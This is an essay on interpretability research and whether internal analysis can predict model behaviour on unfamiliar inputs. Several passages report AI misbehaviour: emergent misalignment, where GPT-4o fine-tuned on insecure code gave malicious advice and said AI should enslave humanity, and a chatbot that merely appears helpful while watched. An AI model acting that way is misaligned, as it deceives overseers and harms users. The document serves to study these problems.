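Value probing takes less computation because it doesn't rerun the familiar prompts. The researchers train a simple classifier to read the variable's value, "first" or "second", from the same directions. On a new prompt, the score is the probability the classifier gives to the more likely value. If the activations lie halfway between the two, the score is close to 50% and the answer is suspect.

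Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which helps when mistakes are rare. But both mainly check how clearly the answer depends on the variable, not whether the variable has the right value. If the network treated the second name as the first but otherwise computed normally, its wrong answer could still pass both checks. The results suggest this was rare on the names task, but it could matter more for a network that makes systematic errors.

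The researchers compared their methods with two standard ones that use no information about how the network solves the task. Confidence scores use the probability the network assigned to its own answer. Correctness probes are classifiers trained on right and wrong answers, usually using the activations at the last token of the prompt.

They measured success by AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect method has an AUC-ROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC-ROC of 0.5.

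### Ten changes to the prompts

Besides the names task, the network had to judge whether a price was within a range, name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice questions from an exam-style test called MMLU, and obey an instruction not to answer questions about Harry Potter. For each task, Huang and colleagues chose two changes to the prompts that left the task the same but made the network less accurate. Replacing American names with those of Chinese poets, for instance, reduced its accuracy from 98% to 83%.

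Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. These are the results for one change per task, using the better version of each method where there were several:

| Change to the prompts | Confidence score | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of Chinese poets | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
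| Prices in another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Example cities all from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Misleading extra option in MMLU | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter question reworded | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

On familiar prompts, many features predicted mistakes about equally well. After the prompts changed, only a few still did, mostly those with causal effects on the answer. For example, the price probe's score fell from 0.955 to 0.627 when the currency changed. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports a similar decline on question-answering tasks, where scores for probes on middle-layer activations fell from 0.58 in distribution to 0.27 off distribution, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

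Huang and colleagues also varied how hard the change was. The prompts about cities began with two examples from one country. The network was 89% accurate when that country was Vietnam and 72% accurate when it was Suriname. One of the confidence scores fell from 0.903 to 0.693 between these two cases, but counterfactual simulation stayed at about 0.93.

The advantage was small on MMLU, and confidence scores did slightly better on the familiar version of the test. MMLU questions about abstract algebra and international law have little in common except their multiple-choice format, and the researchers knew something about how the network selects an option but not how it works out which option is right. They also knew only part of the mechanism for the Harry Potter task. Counterfactual simulation's lead on reworded questions in that task was within the variation between runs. Because the Harry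 Potter task is the one most like refusing a harmful request, the result is less encouraging for safety than the average suggests.

Causal influence wasn't enough to make a feature a good predictor, either. Some features in early layers strongly affected the answer but hardly predicted whether it would be right. Huang and colleagues think the network computes these features easily whether or not it later makes a mistake. For example, a network might identify the names in a sentence correctly and then output the wrong one.

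A later paper, *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026), found weaker results. The researchers asked two networks to judge whether programs were correct, then tried to predict which verdicts were right. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, value probing did best when the programs were in a different programming language, beating the best non-causal method by 0.04 on average. It had no consistent advantage for gpt-oss-20b, or on a different set of programming problems. Even for Qwen3-Coder, the gain came from reading the right directions, and patching them into other prompts added nothing. The causal search may therefore be useful mainly for choosing where to put a probe.

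### Networks that learned different rules

Li and colleagues compared many networks with one another, namely the ones they had trained on ambiguous strings of parentheses. These were 270 small transformers, which labeled each string true or false. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule adds that, reading from left to right, there must never have been more closing parentheses than opening ones. If *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) are the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first *j* symbols of a string of length *n*, the rules are:

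counting: *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*)

nesting: *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*), and *o*(*j*) ≥ *c*(*j*) for every *j*

The string "())(" has two opening and two closing parentheses, so it is true under the counting rule. But its first three symbols include two closing parentheses and only one opening one, so it is false under the nesting rule. The training data contained no strings for which the two rules give different answers. Half were true under both rules, like "(())", and half were false under both, like "()))".

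The networks differed in their number of layers (one to three), number of attention heads, random starting weights, order of training data and weight decay (a pressure during training to keep weights small). All labeled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. The researchers tested them on 1,000 strings like "())(". Some networks labeled nearly all of these true, as the counting rule requires, and others labeled most of them false.

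Eighteen one-layer networks called an unfamiliar string true if it began with an opening parenthesis and false if it began with a closing one. They can't have been using this shortcut on familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the false ones. Many other one-layer networks seemed to use a similar shortcut early in training. Li and colleagues therefore suspect that the eighteen had kept a circuit from that stage, which the rest of the network suppressed on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. All eighteen had trained without weight decay, which tends to remove unused circuits. If their explanation is right, a circuit with no visible effect in distribution can determine the network's behavior off distribution.

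### Heads that work against the rule they predict

To predict which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues examined its attention heads on familiar strings only. They called a position a violation if the string had more closing than opening parentheses up to that point. In "())(", only the third symbol is a violation. In some networks, one or more heads distinguished violations from other positions by giving them different amounts of attention just before the network produced its label.

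These heads were mostly of two types. A violation-detecting head always gives more attention to violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the last symbol is a violation, and otherwise gives more attention to the symbols that aren't violations. In "())(", only the third symbol is a violation, so a violation-detecting head would favor it and a sign-matching head would favor the other three. Among networks with either type, about nine in ten had a sign-matching head.

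The heads were good predictors. Of the two- and three-layer networks that had one, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. Not having one was less informative, because about a third of the networks that mostly followed the rule had none.

The researchers also tested the prediction on networks they had set aside. Using the heads, they could distinguish nesting networks from the rest with an AUC-ROC of 0.85. Using only the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay, they did better, at 0.95. But looking inside the networks was most useful when the training recipe was new. When the researchers set aside every network with a particular combination of depth and weight decay, the heads still gave 0.73, while the training and architecture settings gave 0.54, close to chance.

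If the heads carry out the nesting rule, disabling them should make networks follow it less. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. Networks with violation-detecting heads then followed the nesting rule less, but networks with sign-matching heads followed it more. Disabling one head at a time gave the same pattern, as did replacing each head's attention with its average. Having sign-matching heads therefore predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule, even though those heads made it follow the rule less.

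Nobody knows exactly why this happens, but Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are a side effect of learning to nest, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings. Some evidence suggests that the heads behave differently on unfamiliar strings. These strings have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so their last symbol is never a violation, and a sign-matching head should always favor the other positions. But 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favored violations on unfamiliar ones.

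The effect of ablation on familiar strings did little to predict its effect on unfamiliar ones. Ablation reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the sizes of the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues think the networks may have backup circuits that make up for the damage in distribution but become unreliable elsewhere.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026), a small single-author study, found a related problem in GPT-2 small. Some sparse autoencoder features responded to particular names in the Mary and John task. When the names or the wording changed, these features responded much as before, but their effects on the answer became much weaker. By contrast, the best-known name mover head kept nearly all of its effect when the prompts were reworded. A feature can therefore keep responding to something after losing much of its effect,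 which makes an encouraging result from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) harder to interpret. In that paper, Anthropic researchers found that features learned only from text also responded to images of the same things. This suggests that a feature's meaning can carry over to very different inputs, but its effect on behavior needs a separate test.

### Predicting how networks form questions

Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on 79 small language networks that turned English statements into questions. In distribution, a network turned "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, because the two were always the same word in the training data.

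Moving the first auxiliary in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

In 59 of the 79 networks, the researchers found a head that attended strongly to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences. The reported figures imply that about three quarters of those 59 mostly moved the main auxiliary on unfamiliar sentences, compared with about 40% of the other 20. Having such a head therefore helps predict how a network will treat unfamiliar sentences, but much less reliably than the heads in the parentheses networks did. Ablating the heads left the networks' behavior essentially unchanged, in and out of distribution.

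It is also unclear what these heads were tracking. In familiar sentences the main auxiliary was always the first one, so a head that attended to it could have been following either rule. The heads predicted behavior fairly well, even though the researchers couldn't confirm their description of them from familiar sentences alone.

### Why the experiments don't contradict each other

Huang and colleagues predicted which answers from a single network were wrong, while Li and colleagues predicted which of many networks had learned a rule. Huang and colleagues also recorded the network's activations on each unfamiliar prompt, so they could check whether the known mechanism was still operating, whereas Li and colleagues had activations only on familiar strings.

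A part that doesn't cause a behavior can still predict it across many networks if training tends to produce the two together. The prediction can fail when conditions change, as the barometer's forecasts can, for example when new networks are trained differently. The drop from 0.85 to 0.73 on unfamiliar training recipes may be a mild case of this, even though those networks had the same basic design and learned from the same kind of data.

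Neither experiment tested the other's finding. Li and colleagues didn't check whether a causal feature would have predicted the rule better than the attention patterns did. Huang and colleagues compared features within a single network, so they had no differences in training to use for prediction. Together, the experiments suggest that a part can predict a behavior without causing it, but that causal parts are likely to predict better when someone is checking one network's answers and already understands the mechanism.

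### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues offer a way to keep these claims apart. They use a ladder of causal claims from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which for refusal would go as follows:

- Association: a certain pattern of activation tends to occur when the chatbot refuses.
- Intervention: changing the pattern changes how often the chatbot refuses on the tested prompts.
- Counterfactual: on this particular prompt, the chatbot would have refused if the pattern had been different.

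Evidence for one claim on this list doesn't establish the claims below it. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. For example, a paper might report a patching experiment and then say that a component "encodes" a concept or that the researchers found "the circuit" for a task. This was a pilot study, and the result depends on how strongly one reads such words. Joshi and colleagues attribute the problem to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings.

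Networks with the sign-matching heads tend to follow the nesting rule, and this association held up on networks that Li and colleagues had set aside. But ablation showed that the heads do not cause networks to follow the rule. Someone who assumed they did might try to strengthen the rule by strengthening the heads, which would probably backfire.

However, stronger causal evidence doesn't necessarily apply to more conditions. Joshi and colleagues point out that even if researchers show that a change would have made a chatbot refuse one prompt, they can't conclude the same about other prompts without knowing more about how the chatbot works. A well-tested association could therefore predict refusals in Welsh better than a causal claim tested only in English.

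Some researchers, including Neel Nanda, would rather judge interpretability by its success on well-chosen practical tasks than by whether it uncovers the true mechanism. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is evidence about other situations only if it rules out mechanisms that would pass the task but fail elsewhere. This seems right, but it also applies to causal experiments such as the ablations on familiar strings, which didn't rule out the surprises on unfamiliar ones.

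Lee and colleagues propose that claims about a network's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards. They rate attention-based methods lowest, judging that they meet none. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this rating is too harsh, at least when researchers state in advance which attention pattern they are looking for and test the prediction on new networks.

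### One network and no population

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It usually concerns one network. To predict that network's behavior as Li and colleagues did, a developer would need many comparable networks whose off-distribution behavior was already known, including some that had behaved badly, and nobody trains hundreds of copies of a leading chatbot for this purpose. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that individual heads are likely to play a less distinct role in larger networks.

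A developer could instead train many small test networks, give some of them a flaw, and look for internal signs that distinguish the flawed ones. But planted flaws may leave different traces from flaws that arise in ordinary training. The developer would also have to extrapolate from small networks to a large one, which is more like applying results from rats to humans than like studying the same network on new inputs.

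Counterfactual simulation fits the situation better, because it works on a single network and needs no examples of failure. But researchers must already know the mechanism that produces the right behavior, and they get a result only after the network has received the input. The method could therefore serve as an alarm while the network is in use, but it couldn't show beforehand that the network will behave well.

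Such an alarm would also need to be much more accurate than the scores above might suggest. Huang and colleagues tested their methods on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Suppose an alarm flags 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. On a balanced test, 90% of its warnings would be correct. But if a network fails only once in 10,000 answers, the same alarm would produce about 1,000 false warnings for every failure.

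The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) is a competition whose task falls somewhere between the two experiments. Entrants receive an olympiad-level mathematics problem and a network that solves it, and they have to predict whether the network will still be right on most variants of the problem, such as a geometry problem with different side lengths. A safety case also has to use one success to support a prediction about inputs that differ from it in some specified way, but the competition's organizers can generate the variants and check the answers, which isn't possible in most safety cases.

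The organizers tried two simple methods on one network with 8 billion parameters. A probe on the activations at the last token of the problem was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the network's confidence while it reasoned was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures varied by about 8 and 10 percentage points between parts of the data, so it is uncertain which method is more accurate. Neither method used a causal account of how the network solves the problem.

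Štefánik and colleagues allow entrants to use any signal, including weights, activations and ordinary output statistics. To show that mechanistic knowledge helps, a winning entry would therefore have to use such knowledge and beat the best entries that didn't. Entries are due by 25 October 2026 and the workshop is on 11 December, according to the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website.

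## At what level should the explanation be given?

Huang and colleagues used a single variable, whether the answer is the first or the second name, to describe how Llama handles the Mary and John task. They could also have listed the activations along certain directions, or billions of multiplications. All three would describe the same computation, but they support different predictions. The single-variable description applies immediately to names that nobody has tried, while applying the list of multiplications to a new prompt requires carrying them out, which amounts to running the network.

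### Two senses of "level"

Philosophers of mechanisms use "level" to describe how parts are nested within wholes. The roundworm's backward movement is at one level, its neurons are a level below, and the ion channels in those neurons are lower still. As Williams and colleagues explain, we can always ask how a part works, and the answer is often another, smaller mechanism. Similarly, a circuit in a transformer contains attention heads, and a head contains weights.

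David Marr, who studied vision, used "level" differently. In 1982 he distinguished three levels at which to describe anything that processes information. The computational level covers what it computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level covers how the hardware carries them out. For example, the network that adds modulo 113 computes the remainder when a sum is divided by 113. Its algorithm turns numbers into angles and combines them, and its implementation is a series of matrix multiplications and the chips that perform them. The algorithm is a less detailed description of the same network that the weights describe, not a larger part of it.

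Knowing all of a network's weights isn't enough to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that interpretability depends on the unproven conjecture that people can understand the algorithms in networks that generalize well. If the conjecture is false, there may be no useful level of explanation between the weights and the behavior.

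Researchers also disagree about whether there is one correct level. A sparse autoencoder can find coarser or finer features depending on the experimenter's choices. Many researchers take this as a sign that they haven't found the true features yet. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single true set, and would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. This seems right for off-distribution prediction, though researchers then have to decide what to predict before choosing a level.

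### The case for leaving out the implementation

Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argue in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (2013) that some explanations work because they ignore what the parts are made of. For example, in one wiring pattern that recurs in gene regulation, protein X switches on production of protein Y, and the cell makes protein Z only when both X and Y are present. Y takes time to build up, so a brief burst of X produces no Z, but a long one does. This wiring filters out brief signals whichever proteins are involved, so a biologist who finds it in another species can make the same prediction there.

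In *Causation in Biology* (2010), Woodward makes a related argument about stability, using Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a scarlet card, the explanation "because the card was scarlet" wrongly implies that it would have ignored a crimson one, whereas "because the card was red" gives the right prediction for both. Woodward also calls lower-level details conditionally irrelevant if they make little or no further difference once we know the higher-level facts, and an explanation can safely omit them. For instance, given the temperature and volume of a jar of gas, the exact positions of the molecules hardly affect the pressure.

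But a detail that is irrelevant under familiar conditions may matter under unfamiliar ones. Anyone who knows that a pocket calculator adds can predict its answer to almost any sum without knowing about its circuits. If the display has eight digits, though, 99,999,999 + 1 produces an error, which you couldn't predict from the rules of arithmetic alone. Similarly, the gene circuit filters out only bursts too short for Y to build up, and the cutoff depends on chemical rates that the wiring diagram leaves out.

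### When does an algorithm describe a network?

The most developed answer is a theory called causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the mathematics, and Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, apply it to the philosophical question of what it takes for a system to carry out an algorithm. The theory requires a translation from the network's internal states to the values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm describes the network if it doesn't matter whether one intervenes first or translates first:

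τ(Run(*L* with change *i*)) = Run(*H* with change ω(*i*))

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm, τ translates states and ω translates changes. On the left, a researcher changes the network, lets it run and translates the result. On the right, the researcher makes the corresponding change to the algorithm and runs it.

Geiger and his co-authors illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. It involves two pairs of objects, and the question is whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) matches the relation within the second. An obvious algorithm has three variables besides the inputs:

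- *B*₁ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, and 0 otherwise.
- *B*₂ is 1 if the last two inputs are equal, and 0 otherwise.
- *C* is 1 if *B*₁ equals *B*₂, and 0 otherwise.

A version of their example network takes four inputs, *x*₁ to *x*₄, each of which is 0 or 1. Two hidden units compute max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), so both are zero when the first two inputs are equal. Their sum, *d*₁, is the gap between those inputs. Two more units do the same for the last two inputs, and their sum is *d*₂. The later layers then compute:

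*y* = max(0, |*d*₁ − *d*₂| − 0.99(*d*₁ + *d*₂))

In the translation, *B*₁ is 1 if the first two hidden units are equal, *B*₂ is 1 if the other two are equal, and *C* is 1 if *y* is 0.

Suppose the input is 1, 0, 1, 1. The first pair differs and the second pair matches, so the algorithm has *B*₁ = 0, *B*₂ = 1 and *C* = 0. In the network, *d*₁ = 1 and *d*₂ = 0, so *y* = 0.01, which also translates to *C* = 0. If we replace the values of the first two hidden units with those from an input that begins 1, 1, both become zero, so *d*₁ and *y* become 0, which translates to *C* = 1. The corresponding change in the algorithm sets *B*₁ to 1, which equals *B*₂, so *C* is again 1. The network and the algorithm give the same *C* here and for every other combination of these inputs and patches, so the algorithm describes the network exactly.

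However, some of the algorithm's predictions for numbers other than 0 and 1 are wrong. If the input is 200, 0, 1, 0, both pairs differ, so the algorithm gives *C* = 1. But in the network *d*₁ = 200 and *d*₂ = 1, so *y* = 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, and the network gives *C* = 0. The algorithm is wrong whenever both gaps are above zero and one is more than 199 times the other.

This is the basic trade-off between levels. The algorithm gives predictions for any four numbers, but they are wrong where the implementation departs from it. The formula for *y* is exact, but one can use it to find those failures only because the network has so few units. An exact formula for a chatbot would have billions of terms, too many for anyone to reason with.

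Trained networks are rarely this tidy. In earlier work on a network trained on the same task, Geiger and others could not match the algorithm's variables to sets of individual units, but they could after rotating the space of activations. Huang and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which looks for such rotations. The match is also usually imperfect. Researchers measure it by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network's output is what the algorithm predicts (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). If the accuracy is below 100%, the algorithm describes the network only approximately.

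An average like this hides where the algorithm fails. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) located such failures by sorting inputs according to whether patches between them have the predicted effect. In one experiment they gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct lists of ten statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and asked who had filled the cup. They hypothesized that the network finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Patching supported this for the first three statements and the last one, but much less for the six in between, even though the network answered more than 98% of the questions correctly.

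They then trained classifiers to predict which new inputs the hypothesis covers. A classifier that used only the position in the list picked out inputs on which 90% of patches worked as predicted. One that used sparse autoencoder features reached 98%. Developers could use a classifier like this to detect inputs to which an explanation doesn't apply. But the new inputs came from the same distribution as the old ones, so we don't know whether the classifiers would be reliable off distribution.

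### Can any algorithm describe any network?

Decades ago, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if this kind of definition allows any mapping from physical states to computational states, then almost anything carries out almost any computation. Searle's example was a wall that runs a word processor. Causal abstraction looks like a good reply because it also requires the mapping to hold under interventions.

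Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this isn't enough. If translations can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild conditions any algorithm for a task describes any network that performs the task. One condition is that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, so a translation can work out from the activations what the algorithm would do with that input. Another is that for each possible output, some state of each layer would produce it, so the translation can always find a state that gives the answer the algorithm requires. Because the translation can carry out the algorithm's computation itself, the description fits almost regardless of how the network computes its outputs.

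Sutter and colleagues also found such translations in practice, using the Mary and John task and language networks with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The translation, a neural network with up to eight layers, achieved a perfect match even for language networks that had random weights and couldn't do the task. When the researchers allowed only linear translations, the match improved during training roughly in step with the language network's performance.

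One remedy is to allow only linear translations, but networks may store some information nonlinearly, and nobody has a principled rule for how complicated a translation may be. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) fixes the translation in advance, so researchers can't adjust it until the algorithm fits. Testing on new inputs also helps. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their complicated translation failed on the new names.

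Geiger and colleagues accept that a network carries out an algorithm even under a contrived translation, because the translation gives researchers control over the network, but they don't think this explains much. The algorithm can predict behavior on new inputs only if its variables correspond to something the network itself uses, so that an unfamiliar input sets them to the right values. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues' successful predictions as evidence that linear translations can achieve this.

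Linear translations can still mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, consider a network in which one direction distinguishes male from female subjects, and an unrelated direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Patching in the value from another sentence along a direction between these two can make the verb plural whenever that other sentence has a female subject, as if English had such a rule. They found such a direction in a network with a billion parameters. It resembles the illusion Makelov and colleagues described, except that the network may normally use both directions, though not together.

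Nobody would believe in that rule, but the paper's other main example is more worrying. People adding 27 and 64 carry a one from the units to the tens, and a benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed that networks might do the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear translation slightly more flexible than a rotation seemed to find the carried digit, because patching it changed the tens digit as expected. But ablating the two dimensions involved reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Backup components could explain such a small drop, but the geometry also counted against the feature, because the direction that separated the problems was at right angles to the one that changed the answers.

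In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), researchers planted hidden pathways in four networks with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the researchers knew which patches had worked by activating them. Earlier checks, which measured how far a patched state was from normal ones, were little help in finding these misleading patches. Their AUC-ROC was at most 0.62, and below chance on one task. A new check scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway made individual units work outside their usual range. The researchers also found that searching for the most effective patch tends to turn up hidden pathways. A high score on the prompts used in the search is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm will predict anything else.

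### Goals and character traits

We often predict people's behavior from their goals and beliefs, without knowing anything about their neurons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he described three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, we work out what its circuits will do. From the design stance, we use our knowledge of how its program is supposed to work. From the intentional stance, we assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and look for the best move. Only the intentional stance is practical against a good program, and it works equally well for programs with very different code.

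Dennett later argued that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. Others want stricter criteria before attributing beliefs to a network. But for our purposes, goals only have to be a usable level of explanation, which means that predictions based on them have to keep working off distribution.

Explanations in terms of goals support predictions across the widest range of situations. If we know that a chatbot is trying to please whoever grades it, we can make predictions about its behavior on tasks that don't exist yet. But the intentional stance assumes that the system acts rationally, and Dennett recommended returning to the design or physical stance when the system malfunctions. Several goals may also fit the same observed behavior. A chatbot that wants to help people and one that wants to appear helpful may behave identically as long as someone is checking.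 Researchers might be able to tell them apart by looking inside the network, if the goal corresponds to something they can find there. Some of the most interesting evidence of this kind so far concerns character traits.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious advice on unrelated topics and said that AI should enslave humanity. On selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and training on secure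 code didn't produce it. It also largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course.

Experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. From a description of the training task, one would expect the network to write insecure code and otherwise stay much the same. The weights and training data determine the result exactly, but the only known way to work it out from them is to run the training. A description in terms of character does better. A programmer who secretly sabotages a customer's software is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but a teacher who writes flawed code for a security class isn't. This fits both the main experiment and the one with the security class, though it's much easier to say in hindsight.

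OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) takes a similar view, that chatbots pick up different "personas" from the text they learn from. To find out what had changed inside the network, researchers compared its sparse autoencoder features before and after the narrow training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that strengthening one feature by hand misaligned the original network more effectively than strengthening any other. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature because it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in GPT-4o's training text. In conversations with users, it was most active on jailbreaks that try to make the chatbot adopt a different persona. The researchers also found the feature in the version of the network that had not yet been trained as a chatbot, so the narrow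 training probably strengthened a character that was already there.

The toxic persona is only part of the explanation, because the network also lost some of its good character. In *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, OpenAI looked at features that had become less active. Strengthening some of them made misaligned networks behave well again, but weakening many of the most effective ones could make the original network misaligned only to a limited extent. This loss is closer to the view in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, which describes narrow training as eroding the network's earlier safety training.

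Two papers from 2026 come closer to prediction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had a small set of persona directions, shared by four unrelated domains, before any harmful training. Keeping the activations out of these directions during narrow training prevented broad misalignment, and adding the directions to the original model's activations caused it. Applying the same restriction to the weights had no effect. The first step of training was already connected to broad misalignment, to a degree that depended on the intent the data implied. A developer could therefore look for such directions before training and monitor them from the start. But this evidence comes from one model, and the researchers already knew what kind of misbehavior they were trying to explain.

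The other paper, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), examined why misaligned networks answer some questions much worse than others. A network's activations on the test questions before the narrow training could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. This is useful because we can know that a network has a bad character without knowing which questions will bring it out. But researchers presumably need some networks that have already had the narrow training to learn how activations relate to later answers, so the method couldn't have predicted the first case of emergent misalignment.

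Before Betley's experiment, someone thinking about character could reasonably have expected trouble well beyond programming. But they could not have predicted that about four in five answers to the selected questions would still be acceptable, or which ones. Both depend on details that a description of character leaves out.

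## Could training history or behavior alone support the prediction?

Someone who saw only the training examples, and knew nothing about the model's circuits, might have suspected that a chatbot trained to give users insecure code without telling them would misbehave elsewhere. If such predictions are good enough, researchers could skip the hard work of reverse engineering, and some think they should.

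### The argument from complexity

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts affect one another weakly and nonlinearly. Scientists usually study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists don't track individual air molecules, and few psychologists explain decisions in terms of individual neurons.

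Their main argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind probably leaves out the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones. The weights of a leading network take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up a kilobyte. If it captured everything, they suggest, nobody would have needed such a large network.

This argument is strong against a short explanation of everything a network does, but weaker against explanations of single behaviors, since a few lines of trigonometry explain how a network adds modulo 113. It applies in full to the claim that a chatbot will never help with weapons, because that claim covers every unusual case.

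The comparison with weather is less convincing. Forecasters can use pressure and temperature because differences between molecules average out, and because the known equations for air will still hold tomorrow. Small differences don't always average out in a language model, where a single secret password in the prompt can change all the output that follows, and nobody has found comparable equations for these models.

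Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record, and two of their examples are failures to generalize. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in BERT, an early language model, that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on another dataset it responded most strongly to different sentences. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one skill in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

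They would put more effort into representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. This may well be a better level at which to control a chatbot, though the patterns still depend on the prompts used to find them.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed course less drastically. In March 2025 it announced that it was making sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because they had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Later that year the team, led by Neel Nanda, described its new program as "pragmatic". Its researchers choose tasks that matter for safety, try simple methods first, and judge every method by how well it performs on those tasks. Judging methods this way protects the researchers from explanations that are satisfying but useless,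 but it tests off-distribution prediction only when someone can create the unfamiliar conditions.

### Understanding the network as a whole

Kästner and Crook (2024) take nearly the opposite view in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. They criticize a "divide-and-conquer" strategy in which researchers use a separate method for each context. One such method, LIME, fits a simple formula that shows which parts of an input most influenced one classification. Kästner and Crook argue that many such explanations, even taken together, don't explain how the whole network works. They think safety requires an explanation of the whole network because nobody can test every input.

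One example is CLIP, a network that learned to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the parts of the image that influenced this classification shows that the label mattered, but not why. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images and to written words, which explained the mistake and made similar ones easy to predict.

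This is good evidence that mechanistic knowledge can reveal a weakness that ordinary tests miss. It does little to show that one needs to understand the whole network, since knowing about one type of neuron was enough to give people reason to suspect labels. Anyone with that suspicion could then have tested it by putting a handwritten label on an apple.

The main example in Kästner and Crook's paper is also a partial explanation. Chris Olah and colleagues studied how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves. The curve-detection algorithm uses more than 50,000 parameters, but the researchers could describe it in a few sentences. They used artificial images to check that the neurons responded to curves in general, whatever their color, rather than to a few curved objects. They then set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, based on their explanation, and it responded much as the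 original did. Rebuilding the detector this way is a demanding test, but the explanation covers only InceptionV1's first five layers.

The disagreement is partly about the word "mechanistic". Kästner and Crook count representation engineering as mechanistic because it looks for the parts of a trained network that carry out particular functions, whereas Hendrycks and Hiscott present it as the alternative to mechanistic approaches. They also disagree about how much of a network anyone can understand. Nobody yet has the account of a whole leading chatbot that Kästner and Crook want.

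### Predicting from what training rewards

Doctors don't need to know how antibiotic resistance works to predict that heavy use of an antibiotic will favor resistant bacteria. An etiological explanation of a network, which describes how training shaped it, might support similar predictions. In reinforcement learning (RL), a network generates answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If researchers know what the grader rewards, they may be able to predict which traits training will favor.

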